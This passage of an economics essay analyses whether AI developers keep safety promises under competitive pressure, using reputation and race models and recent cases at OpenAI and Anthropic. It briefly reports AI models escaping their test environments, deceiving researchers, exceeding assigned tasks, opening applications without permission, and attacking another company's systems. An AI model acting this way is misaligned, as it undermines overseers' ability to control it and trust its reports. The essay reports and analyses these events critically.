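In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield discuss when developers can resist that pressure. They treat safety as a collective action problem, in which developers might all prefer that everyone be careful, but each is tempted to cut corners. They argue that cooperation is more likely if developers trust each other to cooperate and expect to gain a lot when everyone does. It also helps if a developer loses little by being careful when others aren't, gains little by cheating when others are careful, and expects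 a bad result if everyone cuts corners.

In the noisy case, our developer can lose only about $42 million of its yearly rent to less careful rivals before its own promise fails. Entry makes a loss that large more likely, and it also makes trust harder because there are more companies to watch. Some developers have responded with safety pledges that depend on what their rivals do, which a later section examines.

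### How strong is the competition now?

Customers who don't need the most capable model can use cheap open-weight models, which developers release for download, instead. The best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, so they put less pressure on prices for the hardest work.

In March 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. This fall in prices doesn't show that rents are shrinking, because the cost of running models has also fallen.

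A capable, cheap rival doesn't necessarily reduce the reward for being trusted either. If many models can do the same work, trust may be one of the few things a developer can still charge extra for, though the cheap model limits how much. Suppose our insurer could use an open-weight model with a 30 percent yearly chance of a $10 million incident, or the careful developer's model with a 5 percent chance. The insurer would pay at most $2.5 million more a year for the careful developer's model. The developer would need at least 264 such customers to pay for its $400 million of testing and still earn the $258 million rent that keeps it honest.

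Switching costs seem to be low at first and to rise later. Customers without a long-term contract, including many of Anthropic's, can easily try a cheaper model. Once a business has built its software and staff training around one model, it will find it harder to leave. This is close to the combination that worries Kranton, because a discount can win customers who then stay. It also weakens the threat of customers leaving, which Hörner relies on, because a developer's longest-standing customers may be the slowest to leave after an incident.

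## What does a jump in capability do to old promises?

So far, our developer's situation has changed only gradually, but AI models sometimes make a *jump*, a sudden change in capability that alters how much a developer gains by launching first. Suppose the developer's old model could read insurance claims, and its new one turns out to be able to run a whole claims department. By skipping a month of testing, the developer could sign up half the insurance industry before any rival has a comparable product.

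A jump in capability can raise the one-off gain from skimping, because the developer gets early sales and also saves $400 million on testing. It can improve the developer's outside option, since customers may stay with the only company that sells such a model even if they no longer trust it. It can also bring the end of the relationship closer, for example if the next model will make the insurer's business obsolete. The table changes one of these at a time and shows when the promise fails.

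| What the jump changes | Customers always find out within a year | Noisy case |
|---|---|---|
| One-off gain from skimping | Fails above $2,700 million | Fails above $466 million |
| Yearly rent the developer would keep if distrusted | Fails above $256 million | Fails above $42 million |
| Further years of rent to come | Fails with fewer than 2 | Fails with fewer than 13 |

The developer already saves $400 million by skimping, so in the noisy case, where customers don't always find out, just over $66 million in early sales would be enough to make breaking the promise worthwhile. If customers always found out, it would take more than $2.3 billion.

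A dominant developer can have as much reason to be careful as it had before the jump. If the jump raises its profit by $1 billion a year whether or not customers trust it, losing their trust still costs it $300 million a year. The promise weakens only if customers who would once have left now stay and keep paying the premium. A jump could also strengthen the promise, because an insurer that hands a whole department's work to AI has more reason to pay for careful testing.

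If a jump in capability permanently triples both the gain from rushing and the value of being trusted afterwards, the developer will behave as it did before. The danger is that the gain from rushing will grow faster than the value of being trusted.

### When today's prize is unusually large

In 1986 the economists Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner studied this imbalance among firms that keep prices high by mutual understanding. Any firm can undercut the others and take their customers until the others retaliate with low prices. In a boom there are more customers to take, but the retaliation comes later, when demand has probably returned to normal, so it hurts no more than usual. Cooperation is therefore hardest to sustain during a boom, though the firms can preserve it by charging less then, which reduces the gain from undercutting.

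Malcomson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Investment and Productivity with Relational Contracts*, finds a similar pattern in unwritten promises between two parties. In the model, luck changes how much one side's effort is worth each period, and this period's luck doesn't help predict the next period's. The future value of the relationship is therefore the same whatever happens today, and it limits how much effort the promise can support. Because the ideal effort is higher when luck is better, a promise that can't support the ideal effort at one level of luck can't do so at any better level either.

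Our developer could respond to a jump in capability by promising less, as the price-fixing firms do in a boom. But it would then test less just when a new capability needs more testing.

Malcomson also shows that greater uncertainty can reduce investment even if neither side minds risk. Suppose the ideal amount of testing costs $400 million every year and the promise can support up to $466 million, so the developer does all of it. If the ideal is instead $200 million in half the years and $600 million in the other half, it still averages $400 million. But the developer does only $466 million of testing in the demanding years, so its average falls to $333 million. This makes the relationship worth less, which lowers the limit further. The parties also invest less in anything that makes the work more productive, because it earns a smaller return.

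The effect depends on the kind of investment. Spending on assets that are just as useful outside the relationship, such as computer chips, always falls. Software built around one insurer's claims is worth more inside the relationship, so it gives both sides more to lose if they part and raises the limit. Greater uncertainty may increase spending on this kind of asset.

Malcomson tested the size of the effect with parameters from a 2018 study of business cycles by Bloom and colleagues. In that study, greater uncertainty matched the drop in investment during recessions only when combined with a fall in productivity. In Malcomson's model, uncertainty alone could produce effects of that size. The calculation is about ordinary recessions, though, and both sides in the model can see how much effort went in.

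Customers can sometimes offset a developer's temptation by promising it better future terms. Thomas and Worrall (2010), in *Dynamic Relational Contracts with Credit Constraints*, explain that two parties can do better by adjusting future terms to favor whichever is more tempted now. If a jump raises our developer's temptation to $600 million for one year in the noisy case, its customers could keep it investing in safety by raising its rent from $300 million to about $387 million a year, starting the following year. They would have to notice the jump in time, and the developer would have to believe they would pay. Like a bonus, this is feasible only for large customers with negotiated contracts.

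### When everyone can see the last round

The table's last row assumes that customers keep paying for trust until the end. They won't if everyone knows which year is the last, because, as Klein and Leffler pointed out, the promise then fails in that year and therefore in every earlier year, back to the present. A jump in capability could create a known last year by convincing everyone that models due in three years will make today's arrangements pointless.

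Doubt about the developer's character can delay the unravelling, an explanation that Fahn and colleagues cite from Kreps and colleagues (1982). Suppose some developers are principled and never skimp on testing, but ours is ordinary. Customers can't tell which kind it is unless it skimps, which they discover at the end of the year. If they are sure it will test properly this year, they pay it a premium of $700 million over what they would pay a distrusted developer, which covers the $400 million of testing and leaves the usual rent. If they are less sure, the premium is proportionally smaller.

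In the last year, an ordinary developer skimps, so customers pay $700 million multiplied by the probability that it is principled. In the year before, skimping would save it $400 million but reveal what kind of developer it is and lose it that last payment. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if

400 ≤ 0.9 × 700 × (probability that it is principled),

which requires a probability of at least 63 percent.

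The more years remain, the less customer confidence is needed. If customers think an ordinary developer might skimp, a year without skimping makes them more confident, so keeping the promise earns the developer higher payments later. Each additional year multiplies the required confidence by about 0.63, so it is 26 percent with three years still to come and 6.6 percent with six.

If customers see a one in ten chance that the developer is principled, it will therefore certainly keep its promise while at least six more years remain. If a jump in capability then convinces everyone that only three years remain, the chance that the developer tests properly this year falls from 100 percent to about 39 percent, even though customers think it just as likely to be principled as before. In the noisy case, the developer would need even more of its customers' confidence, because they might not catch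 it breaking its promise.

### A race with only one round

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and nothing after the race matters. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. That team's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

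A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, the outcome of the race depends more on ability than on cutting corners.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The two effects balance at

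s = μ/(en),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more.

The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to show the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows it is weak, or if it leads and knows a rival is close behind.

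In the reputation models, by contrast, better information usually helps, because customers learn how careful a developer is. The information in the race is about how capable the teams are. A public report on a developer's progress could contain both kinds of information, reassuring its customers and alarming its rivals.

Reputation plays no part in this race, since there are no customers and no later years. Teams take precautions only because they don't want to cause a disaster themselves. Our example of the developer leaves out that motive, so it may be too pessimistic about companies whose leaders fear a disaster.

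Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model, including that every team feels the same enmity toward every other and that teams go straight to their final choices instead of reacting to each other over time. In a LessWrong discussion, *AI arms race*, one reader objected that an AI may have to be safe in some respects to work at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. If safety work also makes an AI more useful, a team that cuts it could fall behind. The assumption of a single round is harder to defend for today's developers, who release new models every few months and face the same rivals each time.

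### How likely is a jump?

A jump could come from AI that does AI research, since a developer whose models speed up its own work might pull away from its rivals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday, but people still set the priorities. Over the previous six months, someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

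OpenAI reported faster progress in November. Its agents completed 46 percent of delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. Interviewees credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The agents' performance remains uneven, with success at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failure at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

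Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes a study METR conducted inside Anthropic between August and October. On METR's main measure, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the speedup fell to 1.4 times.

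Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a sensible precaution in a race, but it makes it harder for customers to tell when the developer's temptation to break its promises has grown. Even people with inside access may disagree about whether a jump has happened. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

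The writer Ramez Naam doubts that any of this will lead to a runaway. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he adds that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. At an 80 percent success rate, they implied that OpenAI's agents could handle tasks 33 times as long as they actually could. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

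In January 2026, the best AI model could succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted then that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a newer model had already reached about 12 hours, though the plausible range ran from 5 to 66. Steady but very fast progress can therefore look like a jump to anyone who planned for a slower pace.

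If progress is continuous and rivals catch up within months, no round of dealings is clearly the last. A developer that rushes one launch will soon need customers to trust it with the next, and its rents have time to grow along with the temptation to underinvest in safety. A month's head start also brings only about a month's extra sales, rather than permanent control of the market.

Caution may also require less sacrifice than it appears to. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for Astra-class training fell by 59 percent the next week, but OpenAI reported that other models used about 85 percent of the freed capacity. A developer that holds back one model can still use its chips for others, although the launch of that model is delayed.

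If customers always find out about skimping, the promise is fairly safe when leads are short, because a one-month head start would have to be worth $2,300 million to break it, and few would be. Short leads help much less in the noisy case, where a head start worth $67 million is enough to break the promise, and some developers may gain that much from an ordinary launch.

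## Have AI developers kept their safety promises under pressure?

If a developer can gain more from an ordinary launch than its reputation is worth, we would expect it to break promises when keeping them requires a large sacrifice. Developers have made enough public promises since 2023 to test this roughly. The most informative promises are those that required a large sacrifice and that outsiders could easily check, but few promises met both conditions.

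### Two promises from 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. Keeping the promise would leave OpenAI fewer chips to serve ChatGPT's customers and train its next model. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept the promise, because it published neither its total computing power nor the team's share.

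For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team that was promised this computing power. They said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting 20 percent. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into the four-year promise. One of the two, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

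Leike moved to Anthropic, so OpenAI probably lost some talent by breaking its promise. The broken promise had no visible effect on customers. In August 2024, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users, twice as many as the previous November.

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to let outsiders test their models before release and to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft. Nine more companies joined later.

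*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric based on the commitments to grade all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was little more than half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

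A company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret would also score zero, so these grades measure openness better than conduct. OpenAI came first even though Kahn's sources say that during part of the same period it was breaking its computing promise, which wasn't one of the eight.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained a more demanding promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the required safeguards were ready.

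Outsiders could see whether Anthropic released a model, but they relied mostly on the company to tell them whether the model had reached a dangerous level. The promise also had an escape clause, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces through its versions. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The broader October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act.

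The policy's first big test came in May 2025, when Anthropic wasn't sure whether its newest models had reached the level that called for stronger protection against chemical and biological weapons. It applied that protection anyway, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic (2026) later said it had managed this at "reasonable costs."

Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard that month, so that it no longer had to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people misusing one. The argument may be right, but the timing shows that a developer can make a promise easier to keep just before it takes effect.

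By early 2026, Anthropic was approaching a harder test. On February 10, it said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the next threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a case that it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the promise to pause. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what that case would have addressed.

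### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests couldn't show whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing didn't prove that they could help anyone build a weapon. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models existed by the time the trials finished. Second, the US government had become less interested in regulating AI safety. Third, no company could achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible."

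Anthropic added in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that a careful developer that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but it said this would have gone against the policy's spirit.

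The theory suggests that Anthropic would have struggled to keep its old promise whatever its motives. Suppose our developer promises to pause when its safeguards aren't ready, and each month of pausing costs it $400 million. Customers can see a release, so assume they always find out about a broken promise, and that breaking it would lose the developer $2,700 million. The developer would then keep its promise through a pause of almost seven months. If the customers who care about the pause bring in only a tenth of the rent, it would keep pausing for only about 20 days. A pause that lasts until the company can stop the best state hackers might never end, and no finite rent could make an endless pause worthwhile.

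Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the research organization GovAI, reacted rather negatively to the change at first, but became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very expensive response. They preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep.

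Williams and Freund also liked what replaced the pause. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. It kept its existing safeguards. But the goals aren't binding, and Anthropic largely grades its own progress. Williams and Freund would have liked it to commit a minimum number of staff or amount of money to those goals. They also worried that other companies would use Anthropic as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

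Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new version broke a promise that many people had relied on in important decisions. An engineer who chose Anthropic over a rival because of the promise to pause can't get those years back. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't match them. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself.

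Both sides can be right about the text. If a promise has an escape clause in a footnote, people who read only the headline will trust it more than they should, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the impression the headline gave. Only one side had read the footnote carefully, but otherwise this is the same lack of clarity that Gibbons and Henderson described at First Boston.

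### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 also introduced commitments that depend on what competitors do. The table summarizes them as they appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). That version took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2, 2026.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
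| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Rivals are careful | Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those rivals' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
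| A rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard reduces risk significantly more, at a cost Anthropic could match | A significant effort to do as well | Not necessarily |

The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

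METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is close to the threshold in that second test, although METR and the test may measure progress differently. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. In July it specified that steady progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which had proved hard to define. As with the security standard in 2025, Anthropic is adjusting the trigger as its models approach it.

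The first commitment is much easier to keep than the old one because Anthropic can stop waiting once it no longer believes it is well ahead, which limits how much it can lose by delaying. The second is more fragile because it requires strong evidence that every relevant rival is careful. If there are four rivals and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being demonstrably careful, the chance that all four are is only 41 percent. Two developers with the same clause could also each wait for the other to prove itself first.

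Neither commitment covers a close race with at least one careless rival, when the temptation to rush is probably greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it doesn't promise to.

By contrast, under the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI starts with its own requirements and may relax them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

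This resembles the escape clause Anthropic had in 2024. OpenAI's version is better in that the stricter standard stays in place by default, whereas Anthropic has to find strong evidence before its stricter standard applies. But under OpenAI's clause, one careless release can lower the standard for every developer with a similar clause. In both cases, the developer itself judges whether its rivals' behavior meets the condition.

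### Models that developers held back

Developers have still held back several models. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had moved resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

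OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required stricter safeguards once the company saw signs of "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI kept this written promise at a bad time commercially. Its revenue had grown by 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, and some investors were disappointed that it wasn't catching up with Anthropic, according to a Chinese news report, Liu's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026).

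But other models took up most of the freed computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon, though the pause would delay later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again that month after another escape.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive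 researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much revenue this decision cost. The company had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it probably lost only weeks of sales of a better model. Customers would also have noticed the faults. An insurer, for example, has an obvious reason to avoid an agent that lies and opens applications without permission. The decision is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI cares about dangers to people who aren't its customers.

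Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior fits human intentions and values. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that no particular incident prompted the decision. Dario Amodei called six weeks "substantial," because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied by January.

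Amodei also said the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. As far as outsiders can tell, none of the commitments in the table required the delay, which came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Anthropic was more cautious about another restriction. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more powerful model to help build the next. For now, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. The shorter wait fits the company's view that a careful developer shouldn't fall too far behind its rivals, and it also means Anthropic gives up less.

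### What happened to Anthropic's reputation

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called it "not a safe AI company." The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the organizers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop the promise to pause and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The statement had over 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026).

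On the day of the debut, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the company over safety. Nolan adds that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months.

There is little sign that dropping the promise hurt Anthropic commercially. Its revenue more than doubled in the first full quarter afterward, and its stock market listing in November was the largest on record. These figures can't show what would have happened if the company had kept the promise, and some business may have gone elsewhere unnoticed. Still, a large loss of customers would have been hard to miss, even with that growth.

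Most of the statement's signers probably weren't major customers, so they had little business to take away. Employees and potential recruits could hurt the developer more, but outsiders can't easily count the researchers who decided not to apply.

Restraint doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic either. On the day it announced the six-week delay, its shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45, which was 28 percent above the listing price. The rise can't show that investors reward caution, because it isn't adjusted for movement in the whole market and other news was circulating, including rumors that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. But any worry among shareholders about the cost of the delay was too small to stop the shares from rising.

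### Why they held back

Customers learn most about a developer's character from its restraint when a less principled company would have acted differently. Suppose customers think a developer is equally likely to be principled or ordinary, and a principled one would always shelve a model that fails its safety tests. If an ordinary developer would also shelve it 80 percent of the time, because a faulty product loses customers anyway, shelving the model raises customers' confidence that the developer is principled from 50 to only 56 percent. If an ordinary developer would shelve it only 20 percent of the time, their confidence rises to 83 percent. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra looks closer to the first case.

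Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that reputation has more influence than people think, mainly through recruitment. He describes asking new hires who joined because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

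Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. He thinks Anthropic sometimes sacrifices near-term advantage to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

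Fear of governments could explain some of the same decisions. OpenAI's August pause followed an attack by its own models on another company's systems, which could easily have led to investigations or lawsuits. A developer that expects strict rules soon may also prefer to adopt mild ones first and help write the rest. Anthropic's delay appeared in the same essay as its proposals for new laws, so the delay may have been partly meant to persuade legislators. Amodei's concern about safety could still be sincere, since someone who feared a catastrophe would want such laws too.

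In these cases, developers mostly kept promises when the burden was moderate and changed or broke them when it was heavy. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards in 2025, when the burden was reasonable, but abandoned the open-ended pause before it could take effect. OpenAI restricted Astra while its other models used the chips, but apparently never gave its alignment team the promised computing power. This pattern gives some support to the theory, which predicts that developers will break promises when the temptation is large, but a handful of cases can't rule out other explanations. For example, a developer that cared only about safety might also drop a burdensome promise if it believed that falling behind would make the world less safe.

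Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department fits the pattern less well, because the company accepted a penalty from a powerful customer.

### Work behind the promises

All these cases involve public promises. Developers choose which promises to publish, and they have good reason to prefer ones they expect to keep. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "ambitious, yet achievable." In October it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met one of them nearly three months early by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. That is real progress on work that outsiders usually can't see, but Anthropic set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

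OpenAI's safety spending is just as hard to verify. The company estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Liu reports that some online commenters asked what evidence would let outsiders confirm that the new safeguards were adequate. Others suspected that "paused for safety" could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders may be unable to tell such an excuse from a real safety pause.

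Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not the quality of its safety work. Employees can judge that quality better. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to see the complete risk reports. Anthropic now promises the complete version to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited one to the rest. It says some of the information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. The change protects secrets, but fewer people can notice if something important is missing.

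In October 2024, Anthropic listed ways it had failed to follow the first version of its safety policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, which an outsider with the schedule might have noticed. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests without these techniques can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, but the public learned about the weak tests only because the company chose to disclose them.

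## Do laws, audits and liability strengthen reputation or replace it?

The public would not have had to rely on Anthropic's candor about its weak tests if a law had required the company to report them or an outside auditor had checked its work. Formal rules like these can support a developer's unwritten promises by reducing what it gains from breaking them or by making a breach easier to notice. But they can also make losing the public's trust less harmful to a developer, which gives it less reason to protect its reputation.

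### How a rule can help or hurt

Suppose rivals have pushed our developer's rent down to $250 million a year in the noisy case. Skimping saves $400 million and puts $388 million at risk, so the developer skimps. A new law then requires $100 million of the testing, in a form that a court can check, with fines high enough to make developers comply. Skimping on the rest now saves only $300 million. If it would make incidents as likely as skimping on all the testing did, the developer would still be putting $388 million at risk, so it keeps its promise.

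Now suppose the rent is $300 million, so the developer would keep its promise without any law. The same law reassures customers about every developer, including those they distrust, so a developer that lost its reputation could still earn $120 million of that rent each year. Skimping then puts only $279 million at risk, so the developer does the $100 million of testing that the law requires and drops the other $300 million.

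Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found that enforceable incentives can either strengthen reputation or replace it in a model of a firm and a worker. The firm can promise a bonus for work it judges to be good, but no court will enforce that promise. It can also pay a legally enforceable bonus based on a flawed measure. Sears, for example, once paid its car mechanics according to the repairs that customers authorized, and the mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary ones. If the firm refuses to pay the unwritten bonus, workers stop believing such promises but may still work for the enforceable one.

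A slightly better measure of performance makes the relationship more valuable, so the firm has more to lose and can credibly promise a larger unwritten bonus. A much better measure makes the enforceable bonus profitable by itself, so the firm loses little by breaking its word. With the parameters from one illustration of this model, the formulas imply that a firm with no useful measure can credibly promise up to 69 percent of what good work is worth. That share rises to about 74 percent as the measure improves, then falls to zero well before the measure is perfect. By the same logic, a safety law starts to undermine trust when customers will buy from a developer because of the law alone.

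Courts often enforce a promise only some of the time. *Incentive provision when contracting is costly* (Kvaløy and Olsen, 2012) assumes that a court can verify the quality of the work with probability v, which the parties can raise by spending more on the contract. The temptation to withhold a promised bonus is then multiplied by 1 − v. A small v can be enough when the gain from breaking a promise is only slightly larger than the loss. In the version of our example where the developer would risk $372 million to save $400 million, it would keep its promise if a court had a 7 percent chance of verifying the breach and taking back the savings.

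In Kvaløy and Olsen's model, the written contract matters even if nobody goes to court. But better enforcement improves the one-off deals that the parties would fall back on after a breach, which weakens the threat of ending the relationship. Kvaløy and Olsen find that making contracts more expensive to write can strengthen incentives, partly because it makes those one-off deals worse.

### What happens in experiments

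Laboratory evidence is similarly divided. For *The interaction between explicit and relational incentives* (2011), Sloof and Sonnemans had people play two versions of a repeated trust game, one with worse payoffs to represent a bad formal contract. They report that participants cooperated more in the worse version and were more likely to choose it when the game had no fixed end.

Lazzarini, Miller and Zenger found in *Order with Some Law* (2004) that contracts covering the enforceable parts of a deal helped people keep their promises about the rest. The contracts helped most when people were unlikely to deal with each other again.

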